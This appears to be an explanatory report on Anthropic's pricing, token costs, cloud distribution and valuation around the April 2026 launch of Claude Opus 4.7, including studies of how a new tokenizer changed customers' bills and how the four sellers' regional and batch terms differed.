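# Anthropic's pricing, distribution and valuation at the launch of Claude Opus 4.7

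## What was happening at Anthropic when Opus 4.7 came out?

On 16 April 2026, the American company Anthropic began selling Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model that reads and writes text and computer code, at the same price per unit of text as the previous model. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Two days before the launch, news broke that investors were offering to fund the company at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, and that Anthropic was moving large customers from fixed fees to charges based on usage.

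Outsiders had little way to check any of this, because Anthropic was still a private company and had not published its accounts. The revenue figure came from the company, and the reports about the offers came from anonymous sources.

### What Anthropic sells

Seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. It had a staff of 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

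Customers can get access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in several ways. One is the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send text to a model and get an answer back. A retailer might use it to run a customer-service bot. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. As a rule of thumb, 750 English words make about 1,000 tokens, though the count varies with the model and the kind of text. Opus 4.7 costs $5 per million tokens that the customer sends and $25 per million that the model produces. A 2,000-token request with a 500-token reply therefore costs 2.25 cents, and a million such requests cost $22,500.

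Subscriptions are the other main route. Individuals can take a monthly plan, either Pro or the more expensive Max. Organisations can take Team or Enterprise plans, which are priced per seat, with one seat for each employee who has access. Anthropic also offers a free version, which brings in no direct revenue. It books the cost of running the free version under sales and marketing, as a way of finding future customers.

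Much of the company's recent growth comes from two other products, Claude Code and Cowork. Both are agents, programs that work through a long task on their own. Claude Code writes software. A programmer describes what they want, and the agent plans the work, writes the code, tests it and corrects the errors. Anthropic released it as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public that May. Cowork, released in January 2026, does something similar for office work. It opens files, moves between applications and completes jobs with several steps without showing the user any code. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in the prospectus that Cowork caught on faster than Claude Code had at the same age.

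Customers can buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through those services.

### Who pays for it

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Amodei put their share at about 80% around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*.

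The prospectus also divides revenue by how customers pay. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the accounts, takes the split from the notes to the financial statements. Customers paid $3.8 billion for metered usage and $0.8 billion for subscriptions in 2025, then $13.1 billion and $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80% and 20%. The 80% is not the share of revenue that comes from businesses, because individual developers can pay by the token and companies' Team and Enterprise seats count as subscriptions. Anthropic does not report personal Pro and Max plans separately, but they are only part of subscriptions, so they must bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

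A flat monthly fee is a poor fit for Claude because spending varies so much between users, even within companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the heaviest 5% of those who did cost about 20 times as much. An agent that writes code, runs the tests and tries again uses far more tokens than a person typing questions into a chat window.

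The number of large accounts has also grown quickly. When Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round in February, it had more than 500 customers spending over $1 million a year at their current pace, up from a dozen two years before. Eight of the ten largest American companies by revenue were customers. By early April, the number of customers spending over $1 million had passed 1,000. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, up from some 950 a year earlier. Revenue was still somewhat concentrated, with the five biggest customers supplying about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

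Anthropic reported its growth in annualized revenue, or run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $2.5 billion in one month can report $30 billion annualized, whatever it earned in the eleven months before. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that this is not a standard accounting measure and that companies define it differently, with some starting from new orders instead of revenue. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* warns that annualizing one strong quarter can make a business look better than it is. When a company is growing this fast, its annualized revenue is also much higher than what it earned over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 at about $9 billion annualized, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion.

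### Where Opus 4.7 stood in the range

Opus is Anthropic's large model, while Sonnet and Haiku are smaller and cheaper. The number in a model's name marks its generation. Opus 4.7 succeeded Opus 4.6, released in early February, and was the most capable Claude model on general sale. Anthropic said it could do harder programming work with less supervision than Opus 4.6, accept images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models could, and follow instructions more literally.

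Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had unveiled on 7 April but was not selling to the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found, without human help, thousands of previously unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Attackers could use the model to find such flaws too, so Anthropic limited its release to a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The programme gave access to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

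Anthropic wanted to test new safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos more widely, and Opus 4.7 was the first model to have them. During training, the company experimented with ways to limit the model's hacking skills in particular. It also added filters that detect and block requests for prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity work, and opened a verification programme for security professionals with legitimate reasons to make such requests.

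Anthropic announced the $30 billion revenue figure on 6 April, a day before it unveiled Mythos Preview and ten days before it released Opus 4.7, so neither model can have contributed much to it. The revenue came from customers using Opus 4.6 and other earlier models. Investors did know about Mythos Preview by the middle of the month. The Next Web argued that they saw Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as a sign of technical strength, whether or not the caution was justified, but its article cites no investor who confirms this.

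Opus 4.7 was at the top of the range only briefly. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and then Opus 5.5 by the time of the October prospectus.

### April 2026

On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of computing capacity from 2027 on. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described this as the company's largest such commitment to date. To show why it needed so much capacity, Anthropic disclosed for the first time that its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $14 billion in February, less than two months earlier. It did not explain how it had calculated the figure.

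On 14 April, news came out that several investors had proposed a new funding round valuing Anthropic at about $800 billion or higher. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), in a version updated the next day, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had so far resisted the offers but had not ruled out raising money in the coming months.

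A pre-money valuation is what a company and its investors agree the company is worth before new cash arrives, and a post-money valuation adds that cash. In February, investors put $30 billion into Anthropic at $350 billion pre-money, or $380 billion post-money, which gave those investors a little under 8% of the company. The $800 billion valuation proposed two months later was 129% above the pre-money figure, which Bloomberg used for comparison, and 111% above the post-money figure, which The Next Web used.

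The Next Web also reported early talks with Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley about a stock market listing, perhaps as soon as October. It suggested that Anthropic's reluctance meant the company either expected a higher price or wanted better terms before going public.

On the same day, press reports drew wide attention to a change in how Anthropic charged large companies. Many had paid a fixed fee that included a usage allowance, but Anthropic was moving them to usage-based billing, under which a company pays for the tokens its employees use.

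On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in all its own products, through the API and on the three clouds. The price per token was the same as for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic told customers that the new model could turn the same text into more tokens and advised them to measure the effect on their own work.

By 29 April, the proposed valuation had risen again. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to consider a round at more than $900 billion, which could put it ahead of its rival OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up. The sources, again anonymous, described the discussions as being at a very early stage, and Anthropic had accepted no offer. At the end of April, $380 billion was still the last valuation at which anyone was known to have put new money into the company.

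Anthropic published audited accounts in its prospectus of 26 October 2026, so readers can now check the claims made in April. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described this as the biggest public stock offering ever.

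## What did Opus 4.7 cost to use, and did customers' bills stay the same?

Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, but most customers who paid by the token got a bigger bill because the new model split the same English text or code into roughly a third more tokens. In the largest study of real use, costs rose 12% to 27% for all but the shortest requests, which cost about the same as before. One big set of benchmark tests was cheaper to run on Opus 4.7 because the new model wrote much less.

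### The price list

Output tokens, which the model produces, cost five times as much as input tokens, which the customer sends, and they include the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list in force from 12 May, has the full set of prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Service | Input | Output | Cache write, 5 minutes | Cache write, 1 hour | Cache read |
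|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.00 | 25.00 | 6.25 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| Standard, US-only | 5.50 | 27.50 | 6.875 | 11.00 | 0.55 |
| Batch | 2.50 | 12.50 | 3.125 | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| Batch, US-only | 2.75 | 13.75 | 3.4375 | 5.50 | 0.275 |

The cache columns are for prompt caching, which stores text that a customer sends repeatedly, such as a long manual or the earlier part of a conversation. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the normal price. Each time the customer reuses the stored text, it costs a tenth of the normal price. A company that sends the same 50,000-token manual with ten questions in quick succession would pay $2.50 for that input without caching. With the five-minute cache, it would pay 31 cents for the first request and 2.5 cents for each of the other nine, or about 54 cents. The five-minute cache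 saves money from the first reuse, and the one-hour cache from the second.

Caching matters most for agents. An agent works in many small steps, and at each step it sends the model the whole history of the job so far, so most of its input is text the model has already processed.

Batch processing halves the price of both input and output for customers who submit many requests together and collect the answers later. US-only processing, which keeps the computation inside the United States, costs 10% more. The discounts and surcharges multiply, according to Anthropic's online documentation, *Pricing*, so a cache read in a US-only batch costs 27.5 cents per million tokens.

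Opus 4.7 accepted up to a million tokens at once with no surcharge for long requests, so a 900,000-token request cost the same per token as a 9,000-token one. Some tools cost extra, including web search at $10 per thousand searches. The standard rates were the same on the three clouds.

### Earlier Opus models and rivals

Claude 3 Opus, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 all cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut the price by two thirds with Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes one early customer as saying that previous Opus models had been "cost prohibitive". Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 kept the new price.

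Opus 4.5 also needed fewer tokens for some work. Anthropic reported that, at a medium setting, it matched the best score of Sonnet 4.5, then its mid-sized model, on a standard programming test while producing 76% fewer output tokens. Output cost $25 per million tokens for Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so Opus's output on that test cost 60% less.

In mid-April 2026, both of Anthropic's main rivals charged less per token. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million tokens for input and $15 for output, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (2026). Google charged $2 and $12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or $4 and $18 for prompts longer than 200,000 tokens. All three companies charged a tenth of the normal price for cached input, but Google added a storage fee.

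A question about a long report, with a detailed answer, might use 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. At list prices, that request cost 75 cents on Opus 4.7, 40 cents on GPT-5.4 and 32 cents on Google's Gemini. The gap between Opus and Gemini was smaller for very long prompts. With 300,000 input tokens and the same output, Opus cost $1.75 and Gemini $1.38.

*Opus 4.7* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, counts three models as tied in overall ability. On the company's composite of benchmarks, Opus 4.7 scored 57.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 57.2 and GPT-5.4 56.8. By that broad measure, Anthropic was not charging more for a clearly stronger model. But Opus clearly led on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which is closer to what many business customers were buying.

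Per-token prices are only a rough guide to what rival models cost, because each company has its own tokenizer and some models write more than others. To complete the composite, GPT-5.4 produced 121 million output tokens (about $1,800 at list prices), Opus 4.7 produced 102 million (about $2,550) and Gemini produced 57 million (about $700). Opus was still the most expensive of the three, but the gap was smaller with GPT-5.4 and larger with Gemini than you would expect from per-token prices.

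A week after the launch of Opus 4.7, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, double the price of GPT-5.4, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Opus 4.7 then cost the same as OpenAI's newest model for input and less for output.

### Why the same price can mean a bigger bill

A customer's bill is the number of tokens used times the price per token, and Opus 4.7 changed the number of tokens in two ways.

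The first was a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The investor Tomasz Tunguz gives the example of "unbelievable", which a tokenizer might split into "un", "believe" and "able". A tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces produces more tokens from the same sentence. At the launch, Anthropic said the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text, but that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content.

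At higher effort settings, which control how long the model works on a problem, Opus 4.7 also reasoned more than Opus 4.6, especially in the later stages of a long job. Anthropic said this made the model more reliable on hard problems but also produced more output tokens.

On Opus 4.6, the 75-cent request costs 50 cents for its 100,000 input tokens and 25 cents for its 10,000 output tokens. If the new tokenizer raises both counts by 35%, the input costs 67.5 cents and the output just under 34 cents, for a total of about $1.01. To bring the total back to 75 cents, the customer would have to limit the output to 3,000 tokens, which cost 7.5 cents. The original answer would now take 13,500 tokens, so it would have to shrink by more than three quarters.

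Caching doesn't change the percentage increase, but it makes the increase smaller in cents and much easier to offset with shorter answers. Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 input tokens come from the cache, as they might in the middle of an agent's job. On Opus 4.6, the cached input costs 4.5 cents, the new input 5 cents and the output 25 cents, for a total of 34.5 cents. If every token count rises by 35%, the bill rises to about 47 cents. That is an increase of 12 cents, compared with 26 without caching. The same answer now takes 13,500 tokens, and cutting it to 8,670, or by about 36%, would restore the old total.

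A customer who sent long documents once and got short answers had almost no way to avoid the increase. A customer running agents that made good use of caching could pay the same as before if the new model wrote a little over a third less.

### How many more tokens?

Customers could check Anthropic's range because the company offers a free way to count the tokens in a text before sending it. Four days after the launch, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) compared both models' token counts for several files. The system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Opus 4.7 in its own apps, went from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF of mostly text went from 56,482 to 60,934, only 8% more.

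Token counts rose most for images. A large screenshot took 1,578 tokens on Opus 4.6 and 4,744 on Opus 4.7, about three times as many. The increase came from Opus 4.7 accepting images at higher resolution, not from its tokenizer. A small image that both models could take at full size came to 310 tokens on one and 314 on the other. Customers who don't need the extra detail can avoid the added cost by shrinking images before sending them.

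The developer Abhishek Ray tested the kinds of text that programmers send. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that real material from Claude Code used an average of 1.325 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6. Technical documentation used 1.47 times as many, and a file of project instructions used 1.445 times as many. Code grew more than ordinary prose, while Chinese and Japanese text barely changed. The article also cites a website where users had submitted 483 comparisons, with an average increase of 37.4%.

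These tests were small, and people who suspect a price rise may be more likely to submit a comparison. But a much larger sample gave similar results. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* (Summerville) used request logs from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter also counts every request itself, always treating four ordinary characters as one token, so if the ratio of Anthropic's count to OpenRouter's changes, the tokenizer has changed. Opus 4.7's tokenizer produced 32% to 34% more tokens for prompts above 10,000 tokens and 42% to 45% more for shorter ones. The two models did not receive identical texts, so part of the difference could come from what people were asking.

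Anthropic's stated range was therefore accurate for some content but too low for much of what its customers sent. Chinese and Japanese text fit the bottom of the range, while English text and code were mostly near the top or above it. Anthropic's documentation now gives a figure of about 30% for this tokenizer instead of a range that starts at zero. The token counts it lists for the company's built-in tools show similar increases. The same text-editing tool adds 745 tokens to a request on older models and 974 on Opus 4.7 and later ones, or 31% more, and a tool for running commands goes from 244 to 325, or 33% more.

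### What customers paid

Willison expected Opus 4.7 to be around 40% more expensive because of the extra tokens. The increases that customers actually saw were smaller.

Summerville looked at people who had mainly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7, and compared over a million of their requests before and after. Dividing the amount billed by OpenRouter's own token count gives the cost of handling a fixed quantity of text:

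| Prompt length in tokens | Extra tokens from the tokenizer | Change in length of typical answer | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +45% | −62% | −1.6% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +42% | +4% | +27.2% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | +34% | +30% | +25.2% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | +32% | +13% | +21.3% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | +32% | +19% | +11.9% |
| Over 128,000 | +33% | +26% | +15.3% |

Only short prompts got cheaper. OpenRouter found that the median answer to them fell from 302 tokens to 114 with Opus 4.7, which more than offset the model's splitting of text into more tokens. For all longer prompts, answers grew and customers paid more.

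Summerville credits caching with keeping the rise in cost below the rise in tokens. For the longest prompts, 93% of the additional tokens were cache reads, billed at a tenth of the price. But caching can't be the whole explanation. Cache reads made up 56% of the additional tokens for prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens and only 9% for those of 10,000 to 25,000, yet the cost rose by almost the same amount in both groups.

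A second study, Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, uses data from about 17,000 Claude Code users who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Jellyfish, which analyses the work of software teams, used a statistical model to adjust for the amount and kind of work each developer did. Costs rose by 17% on average. The increase was smaller for developers whose sessions involved more reasoning, because input made up less of their bill.

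The 17% probably reflects both the new tokenizer, to which Jellyfish attributes it, and a higher default effort setting in Claude Code. Anthropic raised that setting on launch day, which would have increased the number of tokens even with the old tokenizer. A study of people who switched models can't separate the two effects, though the distinction may not matter much to a customer looking at the bill. Jellyfish also accuses Anthropic of raising prices "quietly", but Anthropic had described the new tokenizer in the launch post.

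Ray's estimate was a little higher. A sample Claude Code session of 80 exchanges would rise from $6.65 to between $7.86 and $8.76, an increase of 18% to 32%. Ray projected this from token counts for one session, so it deserves less weight than the two larger studies.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran its whole set of benchmarks on both models at the maximum effort setting. Running Opus 4.7 cost about $4,406, 11% less than the $4,970 for Opus 4.6, and the newer model scored four points higher. It produced 35% fewer output tokens (102 million, down from 157 million), which more than offset the added cost of the new tokenizer.

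At $25 per million tokens, output would have cost about $3,925 on Opus 4.6 and $2,550 on Opus 4.7. Subtracting these amounts from the two totals leaves roughly $1,045 and $1,856 for input, so the cost of input rose by more than three quarters while the cost of output fell by about a third. Artificial Analysis did not count the discount for cached input. If it had, input would have added less to both totals, and the saving would probably have been larger.

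The same pattern holds for the 75-cent request. If its input grows by 35% and its output shrinks by 35%, its cost rises 12% to 84 cents without caching. With nine tenths of the original input in the cache, its cost falls 16%, from 34.5 cents to 29 cents. The same change in token use can therefore raise one customer's bill and lower another's, depending on caching.

Anthropic said that better results could make up for the extra tokens. It published a chart from an internal programming test that plotted the model's score against the tokens it used at each effort setting, and it called the net effect favourable. On that test, customers got more for each token, but a customer who keeps the same settings may still pay more in total for the better work. One who only wants the old quality may be able to choose a lower setting and pay less.

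Anthropic itself warned that the test's results might not represent interactive programming, where a person keeps stepping in, because the model worked alone from a single instruction. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), published on launch day, says that Opus 4.7 reasons more after each message from the user, which keeps long sessions coherent but tends to use more tokens. This may be why the studies disagree. Opus 4.7 was economical on benchmarks, where nobody asks follow-up questions. Most of the people in the Jellyfish data were presumably programmers going back and forth with the model, and their costs rose.

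None of these studies settles whether customers got better value. Summerville measured the cost of a given amount of text, which leaves out any savings from needing fewer attempts at a job on Opus 4.7. Jellyfish came closer by accounting for the amount of work done, but its figure doesn't reflect the quality of the code. Ray ran a small quality test with only 20 prompts. Opus 4.7 followed strict instructions five percentage points more often than Opus 4.6, which could be a difference of one prompt.

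An unchanged price was still much better for customers than OpenAI's price increase that month. OpenAI had doubled its price per token for GPT-5.5 and said shorter answers would offset part of the increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*, which covers a similar OpenRouter study, reports that answers did get 19% to 34% shorter for prompts above 10,000 tokens, but costs still rose by at least 49%, and for the shortest prompts they nearly doubled.

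### Effort settings and task budgets

Customers could limit the increase in several ways, most directly through the effort setting. Opus 4.7 has five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high") and max. Anthropic recommended xhigh, which was new, for most programming and made it the default in Claude Code, including for existing users who had not chosen a level themselves. Their token use could therefore rise after the launch even if they changed nothing.

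Anthropic suggested the high level for people who wanted to spend less without losing much quality, or who ran several sessions at once. Low and medium were for simple jobs and tight budgets. It said Opus 4.7 did better than Opus 4.6 at these levels, sometimes with fewer tokens. It advised against using max routinely, because the extra spending brought diminishing returns and the model was more likely to overthink. Users could change the level partway through a task.

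Task budgets, which Anthropic introduced as a public test with Opus 4.7, instead let the developer set a number of tokens for a whole job, including the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The model gets a running count of the tokens left, so it can put the important work first and finish in an orderly way. The budget is advisory, so it doesn't guarantee a maximum bill.

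Opus 4.7 also no longer let developers set a fixed allowance of tokens for reasoning, as they previously could with Claude. Instead, the model decides at each step whether to reason and for how long. Developers can influence this by asking for quick answers, though Anthropic warned that they might lose some accuracy on harder steps.

The number of messages a customer sent also affected the bill, because each one set off more reasoning. Anthropic therefore advised programmers to describe the whole task at the start, including the files involved and how they would judge the result, and to combine their questions in one message. It compared this to delegating to a capable engineer rather than guiding a colleague line by line.

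### Opus prices after April

Anthropic kept the price at $5 and $25 for two more models. Opus 4.8 appeared in the price list of 27 May, and Opus 5 followed on 24 July with the same charges for input, output and caching (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By then Opus was no longer the most expensive Claude model on general sale, since Fable 5, from a more powerful line, cost $10 and $50.

Anthropic made its first Opus price cut since Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, according to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026). The cut took a fifth off both rates, so a million tokens now cost $4 as input and $20 as output. Cache reads fell further, from 50 cents to 20 cents, which helps anyone running agents for hours at a time. The batch service is still half price, at $2 and $10, and US-only processing still adds 10%.

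Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 for typical work billed by the token. Half of the saving comes from the lower price, and the rest comes from cheaper cache reads and using fewer tokens per task. This fits a pattern Tunguz described after the launch of Opus 4.7, in which a new model first raises costs by processing text in finer detail and later efficiency improvements lower them.

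Opus 5.5 has a 20% lower price per token than Opus 4.6, but it uses the newer tokenizer, so the same text isn't 20% cheaper. If the tokenizer adds 35% to both the input and output token counts, the request that cost 75 cents on Opus 4.6 costs 81 cents on Opus 5.5 for the same answer text. With 90% of the input cached, it costs just under 35 cents on both models. At list prices, customers were therefore paying roughly what they had paid for the same text before Opus 4.7, and any real saving had to come from the newer model needing fewer tokens to do the job.

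## Where could customers buy Opus 4.7, and what difference did the seller make?

Customers could buy Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft at the same list price if they let the seller process their requests anywhere in the world. Restricting processing to one region cost 10% more, and Microsoft didn't offer that option. The sellers also differed in what they offered with the model. For example, Anthropic and Google ran non-urgent jobs at half price, while Amazon and Microsoft had no such discount for Opus 4.7.

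### Four ways to buy it

Anthropic sold the model in its own apps and through its API, and billed those customers directly. Most could pay by credit card, and larger companies could arrange invoices. Anthropic's documentation lists two location options for API requests, worldwide and US only, so a European company that had to keep its data in Europe needed another seller.

Some features were available only from Anthropic, not through Amazon or Google. One was Managed Agents, a service that ran a customer's agents for 8 cents an hour plus the cost of the tokens.

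Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs Claude on its own infrastructure and sells it through Bedrock. On launch day, AWS offered Opus 4.7 in four of its data-centre regions: Northern Virginia, Tokyo, Ireland and Stockholm. Customers can now send requests from 33 regions. According to AWS's *Introducing Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.7 model in Amazon Bedrock*, neither AWS's operators nor Anthropic's can see customers' requests or the model's answers. When demand is high, Bedrock queues requests instead of rejecting them.

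The charges appear on the customer's ordinary AWS bill, but under Anthropic's name. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* explains that the model is a third-party product, which AWS sells through its online marketplace for other companies' software.

Bedrock customers lacked several features that API customers had, including web search, code execution, file uploads and batch processing, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. On Anthropic's price list of 27 May, Bedrock customers could run Opus 4.6 in batches at half price but could get Opus 4.7 only at the standard price. A company that moved its batch jobs from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock would therefore have paid twice as much per token, and the new tokenizer would also have increased the number of tokens. AWS's separate cloud for US government work had Opus 4.6 at that point but not Opus 4.7.

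Google also runs Claude on its own cloud and bills customers for it. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced the model in *Claude Opus 4.7 on Vertex AI*, a post dated 15 April, a day before Anthropic's launch. Customers could choose worldwide, US or EU processing and got the usual batch discount. They could also reserve capacity, which matters to a company whose own product stops working when the model is busy. AWS doesn't offer reserved capacity for Opus 4.7.

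Microsoft sold Opus 4.7 and billed it to the customer's Azure account, but the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure under Anthropic's data terms. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* calls the arrangement "a commercial integration for billing and access". Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), lists only worldwide processing. Requests could go to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia, and Anthropic stored data in the United States. Customers couldn't pay with Azure credits.

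Foundry was also the hardest of the four to get into. Customers needed a project in one of two regions, one in the eastern United States and the other in Sweden. A setup guide on calinl's personal site lists several kinds of account that couldn't use Claude at all, including those bought through Microsoft's resellers and enterprise accounts in Singapore and South Korea. In *Claude Opus 4.7 is available on Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft's amar_badal (2026) invited customers to start the same day. One customer replied that they had been turned down in both regions for "insufficient quota", and that Microsoft had never answered their earlier requests for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

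Microsoft also built Opus 4.7 into its own products, including Excel and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 now available in several Microsoft products and services*. Each Opus 4.7 request in Copilot counted as 7.5 "premium requests", an introductory rate that ended on 30 April. People who used the model this way were Microsoft's customers and didn't need an Anthropic account.

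### When did the regional surcharge apply?

Some listings give the Bedrock price of Opus 4.7 as $5.50 for input and $27.50 for output, which makes Amazon look more expensive than Anthropic. That is the price for processing in a single region or a group of neighbouring regions. With worldwide processing, Bedrock customers paid the standard price. The price list of 27 May gives these terms, in dollars per million input and output tokens:

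| Seller | Who ran the model | Worldwide processing | Restricted location | Half-price batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Anthropic | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Google | $5 / $25 | $5.50 / $27.50 | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | $5 / $25 | Not offered | No |

The amounts come from Anthropic, but the cloud providers' pages describe the same choices. AWS distinguishes between requests that stay in one region, stay within an area such as the EU, or can go anywhere. Google Cloud recommends worldwide processing to customers who want the most capacity at the lowest cost, since it can send their requests wherever it has free computers.

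Anthropic also applies the surcharge on its own API, so it isn't a cloud company's markup. On Bedrock and Vertex AI, it began with the 4.5 generation of Claude models. Opus 4.1 and earlier models keep their old prices.

Some people paid part of the surcharge without choosing a region. GitLab, which sells tools for software teams, bought Opus 4.7 from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and offered it in its own product. It added a "blended" surcharge of 7% to all requests, whichever seller handled them, according to its work log, *Add support for Claude Opus 4.7*. If GitLab was only passing on its costs, about 70% of its spending before surcharges must have gone on requests with the 10% surcharge.

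Customers who pay extra don't always get processing in their own country. On Bedrock, requests from Canada can go to data centres in Virginia, Ohio or Oregon even at the higher price, and requests from London can go to any of six regions in the EU. AWS keeps requests from Japan and Australia within the country because it has two regions in each. It offers single-region processing for Opus 4.7 in only five places, two of them in the EU. Google offers a choice of the United States or Europe as a whole.

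List prices are also a poor guide to what the biggest customers paid. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and AWS customers can have private offers with their own terms. Two companies could pay quite different amounts for the same model from different sellers, but neither the discounts nor the number of customers who get them is public.

### Why buy through a cloud?

Before a large company can buy from a new supplier, its lawyers have to agree the contract, its security team has to review the supplier, and its finance department has to set up payments. A company that already uses AWS, Google Cloud or Azure has done most of this and can add Claude to its existing bill.

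Existing spending commitments are another reason to buy through a cloud company. Big customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount. Suppose a customer has promised to spend $10 million this year and is on course to spend only $8 million. If its contract lets Claude count towards the total, it can buy $2 million of Claude with money it would owe anyway. Buying the same amount from Anthropic would add $2 million to its costs.

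Security teams also prefer systems they know. Microsoft's amar_badal made this the main argument for buying Opus 4.7 on Foundry, where companies could control access with their existing staff accounts, connect over a private network and keep records in their usual logs. Government customers may have no choice, because they can use only services that passed particular security reviews. Box, which stores and manages companies' documents, offers Opus 4.7 hosted on AWS and lists US federal, US Defense Department and Japanese government authorisations for it.

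Buying Claude through a familiar company doesn't always satisfy a customer's security team, though. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, Anthropic and Microsoft have since moved part of the Foundry service onto Azure's own computers, with a US-only option. But Anthropic still operates the model and handles the data. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that this was causing trouble in Europe, where customers could get an address in Sweden for their requests, but the requests might still go to the United States. Gregor Beuster, an engineer quoted in the article, expected the arrangement to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" and said OpenAI's models were much easier to get approved on Azure because Microsoft runs those itself.

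European companies could avoid the problem by buying Claude from Amazon or Google, both of which had EU processing from the start. But a company that ran all its systems on Azure would then have needed a second cloud supplier, losing much of the convenience of buying through a cloud.

### What Anthropic gives up

Anthropic pays cloud companies a share of each sale for this access to customers. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. This affects how its revenue compares with other companies' revenue, but under any accounting method, Anthropic keeps less from a sale through a cloud than from a direct sale at the same list price.

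Anthropic also gives up some control when it sells through Bedrock, where AWS bills customers, limits how many tokens they can use per minute and decides when new features arrive. Anthropic can't read customers' requests, which appeals to customers because it protects their privacy but gives Anthropic less chance to learn what they use the model for.

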